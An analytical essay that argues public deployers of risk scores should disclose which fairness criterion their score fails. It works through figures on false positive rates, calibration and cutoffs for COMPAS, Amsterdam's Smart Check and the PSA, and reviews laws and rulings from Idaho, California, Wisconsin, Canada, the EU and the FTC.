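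A deployer can publish error figures without naming a fairness criterion. If Broward County had published its counts for Black and white defendants without comment, both ProPublica and Northpointe could have cited them, and readers still would not have known which gap the county considered a problem.

A disclosure that names the criterion a deployer gave up may still not explain why. The *fairness modelcard*, a report that the FairBench software library generates, gives the largest difference in false positive rates between any two groups, explains the calculation, and warns that reducing this difference tends to increase the difference in false negative rates. For Broward the number would be 0.21, and it would be the same if white defendants had the higher rate. The software has no way to determine why a deployer tolerates the gap.

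The City of Amsterdam published its reason for choosing a fairness criterion for a model that estimates how likely it is that someone is illegally letting a reported address to tourists. Its data scientists chose equal false positive rates as their main criterion because investigations burden residents, so the city should investigate only when necessary. They divided one group's false positive rate by another's and accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25.

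The published result is harder to interpret. The City of Amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* reports that the average distance from equality fell from 0.40 to 0.16 after the city mixed old and new cases when splitting the data for training and testing. To calculate the distance, the city inverted any ratio above 1, then subtracted each ratio from 1. If four comparisons had a ratio of 0.9 and a fifth had a ratio of 0.6, the average distance would be 0.16, even though the fifth would be far outside the city's own limits. Inverting the ratios also hides which group had the higher rate.

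### Why the denominator has to be there

In Broward, COMPAS wrongly labelled 805 Black defendants higher risk. They were 45% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested, 37% of the Black defendants labelled higher risk, 22% of all Black defendants, and 70% of the Black and white defendants wrongly labelled higher risk. A disclosure could use the words "wrongly labelled higher risk" for any of these percentages.

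Northpointe rightly objected that ProPublica's table gave the 45% figure beside words that described the 37% one.

Specialists make similar mistakes. As of June 2026, *Algorithmic Fairness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defined the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait divided by the number predicted to have it. The denominator should be the number of people who do not have the trait. Under the entry's definition, the false positive rates in Broward would be 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, and ProPublica would have had no reason to complain about them.

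The error also undermines the entry's account of the impossibility theorems. With the wrong denominator, equal false positive rates are the same thing as predictive parity. A label can have predictive parity and equal false negative rates even when base rates differ, so there would be no conflict to explain. The error is evidently a slip and not a misunderstanding of the dispute, because a few paragraphs earlier the entry correctly describes ProPublica's comparison as one between people who did not reoffend. But a reader who used only the definition would calculate the wrong figure.

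*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) gives a formula for the false negative rate that, as printed, defines a false positive rate, because it counts positive predictions among people whose outcome is negative. This is presumably a misprint, since the paper's text is about false negatives.

A disclosure can easily state the denominator of each rate. The glossary of TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch research report, defines the false positive rate in one line as false positives divided by actual negatives. A notice for the public can avoid the term and introduce each figure by naming the people it covers, as in "of the defendants who were not rearrested, 45%". It can also give the counts, so that readers can calculate rates with a different denominator.

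### A model disclosure for COMPAS

The statement below uses the Broward figures. The reason and the rejected alternatives are invented, on the assumption that the county agreed with Northpointe about which criterion mattered.

> The county labels a defendant higher risk if the COMPAS recidivism score is 5 or more out of 10. Among defendants scored in 2013 and 2014 whom police did not rearrest within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants were wrongly labelled higher risk. Among those whom police did rearrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants were wrongly labelled lower risk. The label therefore fails the criterion of equal error rates. The county accepts this because it wants the higher-risk label to mean a similar chance of rearrest for both groups, and police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who had that label.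 The county rejected separate cutoffs for each race, which could have equalised the error rates but would have given different labels to people with the same score. It also rejected a single cutoff of 8, which would have wrongly labelled fewer people higher risk but missed most of those whom police later rearrested.

The statement gives the cutoff, the size and direction of both gaps, the people each percentage covers, and the outcome, which is a new arrest within two years. The county should add that arrests depend partly on whom the police watch, because without that caveat a judge could read 63% as the chance that a defendant will commit a crime.

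Black and white defendants with the higher-risk label had roughly the same chance of rearrest, but among defendants with the lower-risk label, police rearrested 35% of the Black defendants and 29% of the white ones. A county that justifies its label by saying it means a similar chance of rearrest for both groups should publish those figures too. It should also give the base rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so that readers can work out how much of the gap in false positive rates they account for. Otherwise readers may conclude that the whole gap was unavoidable.

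Readers can also check a county's stated reason against its cutoff. Wu and colleagues argue that the public will trust an algorithm more if its users can justify how much weight they give to each kind of error. If a county considers a missed rearrest and a needless label equally bad, its cutoff should be a 50% chance of rearrest, which falls between COMPAS's low and medium bands in the figures from Flores and colleagues. If a county used that cutoff but said a missed rearrest was several times worse, the cutoff would be too high for its stated reason.

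The two rejected alternatives are relevant, but both concern only cutoffs. The statement does not mention using a more accurate score or making decisions without a score. A county that considered neither option should say so.

The statement also covers only race. Larson and colleagues found that 47.5% of women with a high score were rearrested within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with a high score. A high score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's, and a reader of the model disclosure would not know it. A county cannot report on every group, but it can list the groups it compared.

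### Who could make the statement

Several parties' choices contributed to the error rates in Broward. Northpointe chose the inputs, their weights and how to convert the results to a ten-point scale. It also offered a separate version of COMPAS for women, which Broward did not use, as Larson and colleagues noted. The county decided whom to score and which version to buy. It could also have chosen its own cutoff, since COMPAS thresholds can vary by jurisdiction. Judges then decided how to act on the labels.

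Northpointe could publish error rates by race at each of the nine possible cutoffs, using the data it had tested the score on. It could not promise the same rates in a county with different defendants and policing. It also could not give the reason for accepting a gap between races, because that depends on whether a high score leads to jail or to an offer of treatment, and the customer decides that.

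A judge knows what a label leads to, but sees one case at a time and usually has no data on what happened to past defendants. Broward County's own agencies had everything they needed to do the same calculation as ProPublica, which got the scores from the sheriff's office and the arrest records from the county clerk's website.

The agency that sets the cutoff should therefore write the disclosure. It can contractually require the developer to supply error rates at every cutoff. Courts would also have to report how often judges detained people with each risk label, because otherwise the disclosure would only describe errors in labelling, not in detention.

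Many agencies probably use the developer's bands without ever deliberately choosing a cutoff. Such an agency cannot give a reason for its cutoff and should not invent one. It can say that it adopted the standard bands without considering others. A defence lawyer would then at least know that nobody had weighed the two kinds of error.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam was both the developer and the deployer of Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications deserved a fraud investigation. Caseworkers had previously made that choice. Lighthouse analysed the model and the outcome data, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces the account that MIT Technology Review published with Lighthouse and the newspaper *Trouw*.

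The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged any application with a score above 0.56. Investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements, summon them or visit their homes, but a flag did not mean rejection.

The city tested how the model treated different groups, and Lighthouse set out four possible definitions of fairness, with the figures for the model's first version.

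| Measure | What it divides | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people, by everyone in the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, by everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, by those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, by everyone flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

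The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate. The pattern and its cause are the same as in Broward. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this dataset warranted investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Both shares are high because the city built the dataset from past investigations. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

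Amsterdam prioritised the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions. The city's position was close to ProPublica's, but ProPublica used the false positive rate. Even if Amsterdam had brought the non-Dutch share down to the Dutch 13.7%, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have run a higher risk of investigation, with a false positive rate of 34% against 26% for Dutch applicants. Lighthouse's article sometimes calls the share a "rate", so even a careful reader can lose track of which measure the city equalised.

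The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and the results had no consequences for applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few deployers do, and found that they erred in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

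To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had warranted investigation, they gave less weight to non-Western nationals and more to Western ones, and they did the reverse among the rest. This made the two groups appear to need investigation at more similar rates in the training data. Afterwards, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationals were almost the same, but the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially.

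A poor score may have several gaps between groups that better data would narrow at once. The theorems therefore do not support Lighthouse's claim that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another, a trade-off it called mathematically guaranteed.

In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The aim was to flag fewer applications than caseworkers had, but the model flagged more and was no better at finding those that deserved scrutiny. Lighthouse suspected that the cutoff was too low. That would explain the extra flags but not the reversal, whose cause is still unknown.

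A disclosure based on the corrected model's test results would therefore have been wrong within months. The researcher Hilde Weerts told Cursor, the Eindhoven university newspaper, that one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred (*Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*). A deployer has to date its figures, say whether they come from a test or from real use, and replace them when new outcomes arrive.

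Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased.

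Amsterdam chose its criterion in advance, which gave it a test that its model could fail and helped it recognise the failure. Northpointe, by contrast, had defended its score with a criterion it chose after the errors were public. Amsterdam's choice did not settle every objection. The city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse found that full-time parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction for nationality had widened this gap. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected to the whole project, and the city could not have answered them by choosing any of the four measures. They wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

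### Model cards and public registers

A disclosure also needs somewhere to appear. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that developers publish with a model to report its performance separately for different groups. A model card can include error rates and their denominators, but the developer usually writes it and may not know the deployer's cutoff or reasons.

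Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms in a national register, which is closer to what a deployer's disclosure would need. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights organisation, examined the register, public documents and news reports for the country's ten largest municipalities. It concluded that the municipalities gave too little information about their use of algorithms, a general finding that does not specifically address errors by group.

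Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, shows that a public notice can leave out a lot even when the deployer has tested for bias. The entry, last changed in September 2025, has headings for the algorithm's goal, human intervention, risk management and data, but none for errors by group. In it the city claims that the model treats groups more equally than current practice "on almost all sensitive characteristics", but does not name the exceptions or the measure, or give any figures. The entry marks the algorithm as out of use, but it still describes the pilot as a plan and does not mention the bias that the pilot found.

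## Laws and court rulings on reporting errors by group

A rule about group errors could require a deployer to publish figures for each group, require those figures to meet a set fairness criterion, or require the deployer to state which criterion its score fails. Laws in Idaho, California, Colorado and the European Union, an American prison statute and two supreme court rulings all bear on how scores work for different groups, but none requires a deployer to state which criterion its score fails. Only an Idaho bill included a test that a score had to pass, and legislators removed the test before the final vote.

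### Idaho's test for freedom from bias

The first version of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) barred public bodies in the state from using a pretrial risk score until tests had shown it to be "free of bias" against every class that state or federal law protects from discrimination. To count as free of bias, a score had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for people in protected classes and for everyone else, and "the rate of error" had to be "balanced" between them. Agencies also had to post a validation report online.

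The second part most likely means equal error rates. The first part is harder to interpret because "predict successfully" could refer only to the higher-risk labels that prove right or to all correct predictions.

If the bill's wording refers to higher-risk labels, the bill required both predictive parity and equal error rates. By Chouldechova's equation, no real score can have both when base rates differ, so the bill would have banned pretrial scores wherever two groups had different rearrest rates.

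If it refers to all predictions, the bill required equal overall accuracy and equal error rates. A score can have both, but only in a special case. Suppose two groups have base rates p₁ and p₂ and share the same error rates. Subtracting one group's accuracy from the other's gives

p₁ × (FPR − FNR) − p₂ × (FPR − FNR) = (p₁ − p₂) × (FPR − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates but the same false positive and false negative rates, accuracy is equal across the groups only when the false positive rate equals the false negative rate. The hypothetical Broward label that gives both races the error rates of white defendants would have failed a test of equal accuracy, because its accuracy is three percentage points lower for Black defendants.

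This reading would also have prevented Idaho's courts from accepting more missed rearrests to reduce needless detention, even if they considered needless detention worse. With a score about as good as COMPAS, both error rates would have to be roughly 35%, so about a third of the people who were not going to be rearrested would have been labeled high risk.

Under a third reading, "the rate of error" means the share of all predictions that are wrong. If the first part is also about accuracy, the two parts are redundant, and a score could pass even with very different false positive rates in the two groups.

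The bill had practical problems under any reading. It set no tolerance for differences between rates, although two measured rates are almost never exactly the same. A small rural county has few defendants of some races in a year, so its figures would show very little. The bill also compared people in protected classes with people outside them, although laws against racial discrimination protect people of every race.

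The Idaho House judiciary committee removed the bill's test for bias. Greg Chaney, the Republican who sponsored the bill, said in MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools* that members got "bogged down" in the technical requirements for showing whether a score was biased. According to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, opponents had also asked whether strict rules on bias would hold back reforms that relied on the scores to release more people. Chaney answered that he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones. The House passed the amended bill unanimously on 25 March 2019, after the Senate had approved it, and it is now section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code.

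The version that the Idaho Legislature passed lets the public inspect all documents and data that the builder used to build or validate a pretrial score, along with continuing records of its use. It also lets a party to a criminal case review every calculation behind the defendant's score. Builders and users cannot withhold their records as trade secrets.

Idaho's law does not require figures by group or name a fairness criterion. As MuckRock noted, the amended bill did not require a validation study, though any existing study is open to the public. A defendant can find out whether the county added up the points correctly, but not whether the score wrongly flags people in his group more often than others. A reporter could work that out from the open records, as ProPublica did in Broward County, if the records include race and later arrests.

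### California's undefined "disparate effect or bias"

California's Senate Bill 36, passed the same year, requires every agency that scores people before trial to validate its tool at least once every three years and publish the study, along with the tool's items and weights. The validation must measure accuracy and "any disparate effect or bias" based on gender, race or ethnicity. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, must publish an annual report that includes each tool's "predictive accuracy" by gender, race or ethnicity, and offence type, but the law doesn't define that phrase or "disparate effect or bias".

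Whoever does the validation therefore has to choose a definition. In San Francisco, researchers at the University of California made that choice. In *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, Skog and Lacoe studied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the city had used since 2016. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the tool from 750,000 cases. It scores people from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing a court date and, separately, on their risk of a new arrest, and it adds a yes-or-no flag for violence.

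Skog and Lacoe defined bias as a failure of calibration and tested for it with their profession's usual regressions, the method Hamilton applied to COMPAS. They reported at the start of their report that the new-arrest scale was calibrated by race but not by sex, and that the scale for missed court dates was calibrated by sex but not by race.

They also calculated error rates, counting a score of 4 or more as high risk, and reported them near the end of the main text. The base rates in the table follow from the numbers of people in their samples.

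| San Francisco, people released before trial | New arrest, Black | New arrest, white | Missed court date, Black | Missed court date, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 57.0% | 55.5% | 47.1% | 53.7% |
| False positive rate | 46% | 33% | 23% | 22% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 48% | 64% | 59% |
| High-risk labels that prove right | 63% | 66% | 59% | 69% |

The scale for new arrests passed the calibration test by race but has a gap of 13 percentage points in false positive rates, while the scale for missed court dates failed the test and has a gap of one point. If Skog and Lacoe had defined bias as unequal false positive rates, they would have reached the opposite conclusion about each scale. Both definitions fit the statute's wording, though "disparate effect" arguably fits error rates better.

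The impossibility theorems explain very little of the gap in false positive rates for new arrests, because Black and white people in this sample were rearrested at almost the same rate. If the label had missed the same share of rearrested people in both groups and had been right equally often, the difference in rearrest rates would have produced false positive rates of about 35% for Black people and 33% for white people. The actual rates were 46% and 33%.

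Most of the gap in error rates comes from the cutoff. In the sample, 32% of Black people scored exactly 4, compared with 25% of white people, so a cutoff of 4 puts a larger share of Black people just over the line. The scale is also a weak predictor. Among Black people, those who scored 4 were rearrested only slightly more often than those who scored 3 (60% compared with 55%). Based on the published rates at each score, a cutoff of 5 would give false positive rates of about 16% for Black people and 12% for white people, and false negative rates of about 74% and 76%. The higher cutoff brings the error rates close to equal without changing the scale, but it misses about three quarters of the people who are rearrested.

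Nobody in San Francisco's courts had chosen the cutoff of 4. Skog and Lacoe picked it to match the violence flag. The city's own framework combines the two scores into a recommendation for one of three levels of supervision or against release, with exceptions for certain charges. The published error rates therefore describe a label that the researchers made for their study, and they cover only people whom judges released, which Skog and Lacoe acknowledge is a biased sample. (They also describe the false positive rate at one point as a share of people assessed as high risk. The note under their table has the right denominator.)

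Even so, the report gives group figures and names the criterion it used, which is more than most deployers have published. Christopher Lowenkamp's earlier validation, done before San Francisco adopted the tool, had not examined whether accuracy varied by race or sex, so the new law probably made a difference. The report does not state that the new-arrest scale fails the criterion of equal error rates, or explain why the city accepts that. Skog and Lacoe offered the error rates to help local officials discuss "the tradeoff between predictivity and fairness". Their recommendations ask officials to look into the miscalibration but do not mention the gap in false positive rates.

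Sacramento County uses the same tool but published less about it. Its *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2022) quotes the statute's definition in full and checks for bias in two ways. It compares the AUC for each race, finding no significant difference, and compares the outcomes of people with the same score, which is again a test of calibration. It reports no false positive or false negative rates for any group.

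The second check found that Black people in Sacramento were less likely than white people with the same score to miss a court date, be rearrested, face new charges, or have a new conviction, but more likely to be arrested for violence. So the tool overstated Black people's risk on the first four outcomes and understated it on the fifth. The county's report does not say whether this amounts to the bias that the law refers to. Its findings on new arrests also conflict. It says the curves for the two races overlap enough that there "may be insufficient evidence" of a difference, but a regression one page later finds a highly significant one.

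San Francisco and Sacramento counties used the same tool under the same law, but their reports can't be directly compared because their methods differed. San Francisco's regression tested for differences at each score separately, whereas Sacramento's estimated a single difference across the whole scale and adjusted for how long each person had been free. Neither method is wrong, but the choice of method alone might determine whether a tool counts as calibrated.

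In a footnote, the statewide report, the Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024), defines "predictive accuracy", the other undefined phrase, as the rates at which released people appeared in court and avoided new charges. The report charts these rates by score and race, so it too compares people with the same score. It refers readers to the validation studies for anything more. Its data come from the 17 counties in a pilot programme, several of which had stopped sending case records. By 2025, at least 35 California counties used the PSA, according to slides from the Center for Effective Public Policy (2025).

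### The federal prison statute

Congress came closer to choosing a criterion in the First Step Act of 2018, though it did not name one. The Act required the US Department of Justice to create a risk assessment for federal prisoners, which became PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). PATTERN sorts prisoners into four risk categories, and the category affects whether they can use credits from prison programmes to leave earlier. The Attorney General must review the system every year and publish the review. The review must evaluate "rates of recidivism among similarly classified prisoners" to find unwarranted disparities, including those between demographic groups.

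The First Step Act requires checking, for example, whether Black and white prisoners in the medium category return to crime at the same rate. Northpointe based its defence of COMPAS on the same kind of comparison. The Act does not require a comparison of false positive rates, so Congress in effect chose a form of calibration. PATTERN, the risk tool developed under the Act, could meet that criterion in every category and still place far more Black than white prisoners who never reoffend in the higher categories.

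The Act does not explain which disparities are warranted, so the word "unwarranted" is open to some interpretation. The department must also validate the tool statistically, and it could report error rates as part of that validation.

PATTERN did not fully meet even the favoured criterion. In its 2021 review, the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, found that some of PATTERN's scales for general recidivism overstated the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners. Some of the violence scales understated the risk of some minority groups. Sacramento's results for Black people showed a similar split. The requirement to compare similarly classified prisoners exposed these failures, so a rule that selects one criterion can still produce useful disclosure about it.

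### A warning in Wisconsin and a duty to test in Canada

The courts had to rely on more general rights. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use COMPAS risk scores at sentencing. Eric Loomis argued that their use violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information, because the developer, Northpointe, kept the method secret and he could not check it. The court replied that he had seen the same scores as the judge, along with a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, and could dispute any of them. It allowed judges to use COMPAS, but not as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community.

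The court also required any presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment to include five written cautions, four about accuracy and one about using group data to judge an individual. For accuracy, the report must disclose that the method is secret, that nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population, and that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. It must also inform judges that "some studies of COMPAS risk assessment scores have raised questions" about whether the scores "disproportionately classify minority offenders as having a higher risk of recidivism".

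This wording leaves out the errors reported in the study behind it. A few paragraphs earlier, the court had cited the ProPublica analysis and correctly reported its finding that Black defendants were more likely to be *incorrectly* judged higher risk. The required warning refers only to how many minority offenders the tool classifies as higher risk, which a higher rearrest rate alone can explain. A judge who reads the warning cannot tell whether the concern is about that number, false positives, or scores that mean different things for different races.

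The warning also gives the judge nothing to act on, because it contains no figures and is the same whatever the defendant's race or score. A judge might respond by treating a Black defendant's score as somewhat too high. That would be a mistake in Broward by the calibration standard, since Hamilton found that COMPAS slightly underestimated the risk of Black defendants there, but it might be reasonable by ProPublica's standard. The court did not choose between the two standards and said it was in no position to assess the research.

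The ruling improves on the statutes in one respect, because the judge receives the warning in the same document as the score, before the decision, whereas a Californian validation study is posted on a website. But presentence reports are confidential, so the public learns nothing from the warning. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, as MuckRock reported in its coverage of Idaho.

The Supreme Court of Canada required local testing in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), whereas Wisconsin's judges had accepted a notice that it had not been done. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five psychological and actuarial tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them on mostly non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The tools'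 results could affect Ewert's security level and his chances of parole.

Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep the information it uses about an offender "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". Seven of the nine judges held that this covers the results of risk tools, and that the service had broken the law. It had known about the concerns for years and could have done the research, but had kept using the tools without checking them. The two dissenting judges read the provision as a record-keeping rule that only required the service to write down the test scores correctly. They thought a prisoner who believed a tool was invalid should challenge the decision it led to.

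Ewert lost on his constitutional claims. His claim of unequal treatment failed because there was not enough evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. Matychuk, commenting on the case, called his positive evidence of cultural bias "rather slim" and explained that Ewert was instead arguing that a legitimate concern about bias should be enough to make the prison service produce the research. The majority largely agreed with that argument under the statute. If complainants had to prove bias themselves, a deployer could defeat any complaint about group errors by never measuring them, since complainants rarely have the data.

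The ruling is stronger than *Loomis* because it obliges the deployer to find out whether its tools work for Indigenous inmates, but it falls well short of requiring disclosure of a fairness criterion. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018) describes the duty as showing that the tools are "effective" for these inmates, while the judgment itself refers to validity. The prison service could try to show either with AUC, calibration or error rates, which can give different answers. The majority did not order it to publish anything. They rejected the idea that treating all offenders the same way is always fair, which would make it harder for the service to defend its practice merely by showing that it applies the same tool and cutoff to everyone.

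### Documents for regulators and customers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed written requirements. It classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and police assessments of whether someone will reoffend. For these systems, it divides information about groups between two documents.

The developer must give the deployer instructions for use that cover, "when appropriate", how the system performs for the specific groups on whom the deployer will use it. The developer must also keep technical documentation for the authorities. This documentation must set out how accurate the system is for specific groups, the measures used to test for potentially discriminatory impacts, what the system is designed to optimise, and decisions about "any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions the developer adopted to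 comply with the Act.

That last item is the closest any of these laws comes to a duty to explain which criterion a score gave up, but it is not quite the same. The Act does not mention calibration or error rates, and it defines accuracy by group no more precisely than California does. A developer who kept calibration and gave up equal error rates would have to record the choice only if it counts as a trade-off made to comply with the Act, for instance with its rules on examining data for bias. A cautious developer would probably record it, but another could describe a trade-off between accuracy and speed and leave fairness out.

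The people a system scores cannot read its technical documentation, but they may be able to see its instructions for use, because the Act requires developers to file them in a mostly public EU database. If a bank's supplier reports group performance in those instructions, loan applicants could in principle look it up. Entries for law enforcement systems go into a closed part of the database and do not include the instructions, so the public would learn least about the risk scores most like COMPAS.

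Public bodies that deploy a high-risk system will also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, including possible harms to particular categories of people, and notify a supervisory authority of the results. The deployer writes this assessment, as it would a criterion disclosure, but the reader is again an official. None of these duties is in force yet for the uses described above. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

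Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205, a general law on AI in important decisions such as lending, hiring and housing, in 2024. In 2025, legislators delayed its start to 30 June 2026 so that they could consider changes. The 2024 text required deployers to carry out impact assessments that listed a system's known limitations and the metrics used to evaluate it. Developers had to tell deployers how they had tested for algorithmic discrimination, which the text defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. The state's attorney general could demand the assessments, but the public would have seen only a summary on the deployer's website of how it managed the risk of discrimination. The text did not name a fairness criterion to report on, and a deployer could have written the summary without including any error rates.

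### When a company claims to have no bias

Consumer protection law already forbids deception when a company chooses to make claims about fairness. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had advertised its software as free of gender and racial bias without evidence to support that claim. The order bars the company from misrepresenting how accurately the software works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and requires it to support any such claim with competent testing.

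The reasoning in the facial recognition settlement extends fairly easily to risk scores, though a settlement does not set a precedent as a court judgment would. A seller that called a risk score "unbiased" would need evidence, and the impossibility theorems make that claim hard to support. Northpointe's statement that COMPAS was "equally accurate for blacks and whites" would be harder to judge, because it is true when accuracy is measured by AUC.

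A seller can avoid the problem by naming the measure, as in "equal AUC for both groups, unequal false positive rates", or by making no claim at all. Deception law penalizes false statements about bias but imposes nothing on a company that stays silent, so a cautious lawyer might well advise a developer to remove the word "fair" from its brochure and publish no group figures.

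## Arguments for and against a duty to disclose

None of these laws requires a deployer to name the fairness criterion its score fails, so a general duty to do so needs a moral argument. Kleinberg and colleagues offered a starting point in the paper that proved the conflict. They considered calibration crucial for a risk tool, but added that "it may still be important to know" that a calibrated tool fails the two balance conditions. They did not say why it might be important or who should provide the information, and they did not recommend how to resolve the conflict.

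### The argument in steps

Their remark can be expanded into an argument:

1. When base rates differ, an imperfect risk score fails at least one fairness criterion that people have reason to care about.
2. Which criterion it fails, and by how much, depends partly on decisions that someone could have made differently.
3. The people who bear the resulting errors have a claim to know about those decisions and to contest them.
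4. They cannot learn about them from reports of overall accuracy.
5. So the deployer should publish which criterion the score fails, by how much, against whom and why.

The theorems support the first premise. The Broward data support the second, because a stricter cutoff more than halved the gap in false positive rates. The data also support the fourth, because the accuracy figures for the two races did not reveal that gap.

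The third premise is the most open to dispute. In its favour, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if one group's negatives get higher scores than the other's, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Raghavan quotes Srebro, who helped devise the method of separate cutoffs, as describing the group with more errors as "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. We normally expect an institution that makes some people bear the effects of its uncertainty to tell them so and give a reason.

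But nobody can identify those people when the decision is made. A defendant detained because of a high score never gets the chance to show that the score was wrong. The claim must therefore belong to everyone the deployer scores, since each of them runs the risk of an error. They can contest the policy, meaning the choice of score and cutoff, and error rates are facts about that policy.

An opponent could accept all four premises and still argue that open records like Idaho's are enough. But a defendant would then have to repeat ProPublica's months of work, whereas the agency could do the calculation once for everyone. The records would also omit the agency's reason for accepting the gap, unless someone had written it down.

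### Honesty and accountability

Two different grounds can support the third premise, and they lead to duties of different scope.

Honesty supports a conditional duty to disclose. A deployer that calls its score fair, unbiased or equally accurate invites people to rely on that description, and some will assume it covers error rates. To avoid misleading them, the deployer has to name the criterion it means and the one the score fails. This duty applies to private firms and developers as much as to courts. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, reports that vendors of hiring software use passed bias audits as a selling point. A vendor that does this has a duty to tell its customers which measure the auditors used. Honesty doesn't require the same of a county that never mentions fairness, however large the gaps between groups in its score's results.

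Accountability supports a duty to disclose for every public deployer, whatever it has claimed. Courts and welfare agencies act in the public's name, and the people they score cannot take their case elsewhere. It is a value judgment how many needless detentions to accept in order to prevent one crime, and how evenly to spread them between groups. Narayanan argues that scholars cannot settle how much disparity is acceptable with a better definition of fairness, and that the question belongs in democratic politics. He also warns that agencies may leave it to the technologists who build the model, who have no authority to decide it for the public and may choose whatever is technically convenient. He wants agencies to set explicit goals for these systems that the public can understand. Voters and councillors can debate the choice of criterion only if they know that someone has made one.

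An older argument for disclosure comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. A county might have a good reason to accept unequal false positive rates, but if it would be unwilling to state that reason to the people affected by the errors, it should doubt whether the reason is good enough.

Due process supports a narrower version of the accountability argument, because a defendant can contest evidence only by knowing its weaknesses. A lawyer who knows how often the label is wrong about people like the client can argue that a judge should give it little weight. But showing that this client's score is wrong requires an explanation of the score and a right of appeal. Narayanan distinguishes these from audits of the whole system, and observes that deployers have been readier to fix statistical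 disparities than to offer appeals, partly because appeals require staff and so reduce the savings from automation. Agencies might therefore publish a table of error rates because it is cheap, and treat it as a substitute for hearing complaints.

The accountability argument is weaker for private deployers, so the case for requiring them to disclose rests mostly on honesty. Raghavan notes that disputes about a government's use of algorithms can go through a democratic process, but that what to expect of a for-profit company is less clear. A rejected loan applicant can also try another lender, although this helps little if most lenders buy the same score.

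### Objections from philosophy and mathematics

A deployer who agrees with Hedden that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves can deny that it gave up any fairness. A law requiring it to say otherwise would force it to take the other side in an unresolved philosophical dispute.

This is a good objection to some wordings. A deployer should not have to write that its score is unfair, or even that it "gave up" fairness. But it can report that the score has unequal false positive rates and then argue that this does not matter, as Northpointe did. Readers who disagree can check the figures by their own standard. Narayanan and his co-authors take a position compatible with this kind of disclosure in their textbook on fairness. They regard equal error rates as a meaningful diagnostic that may alert people to discrimination in the wider system, but never as a constraint that a score must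 satisfy.

Another reason to publish error rates applies whether or not the gap is unfair. Raghavan quotes an argument by Hardt and colleagues that requiring equal error rates gives developers an incentive to collect data that predict better for every group. Publishing the rates would create a similar but weaker incentive, because a developer could cite a smaller gap when competing for a contract.

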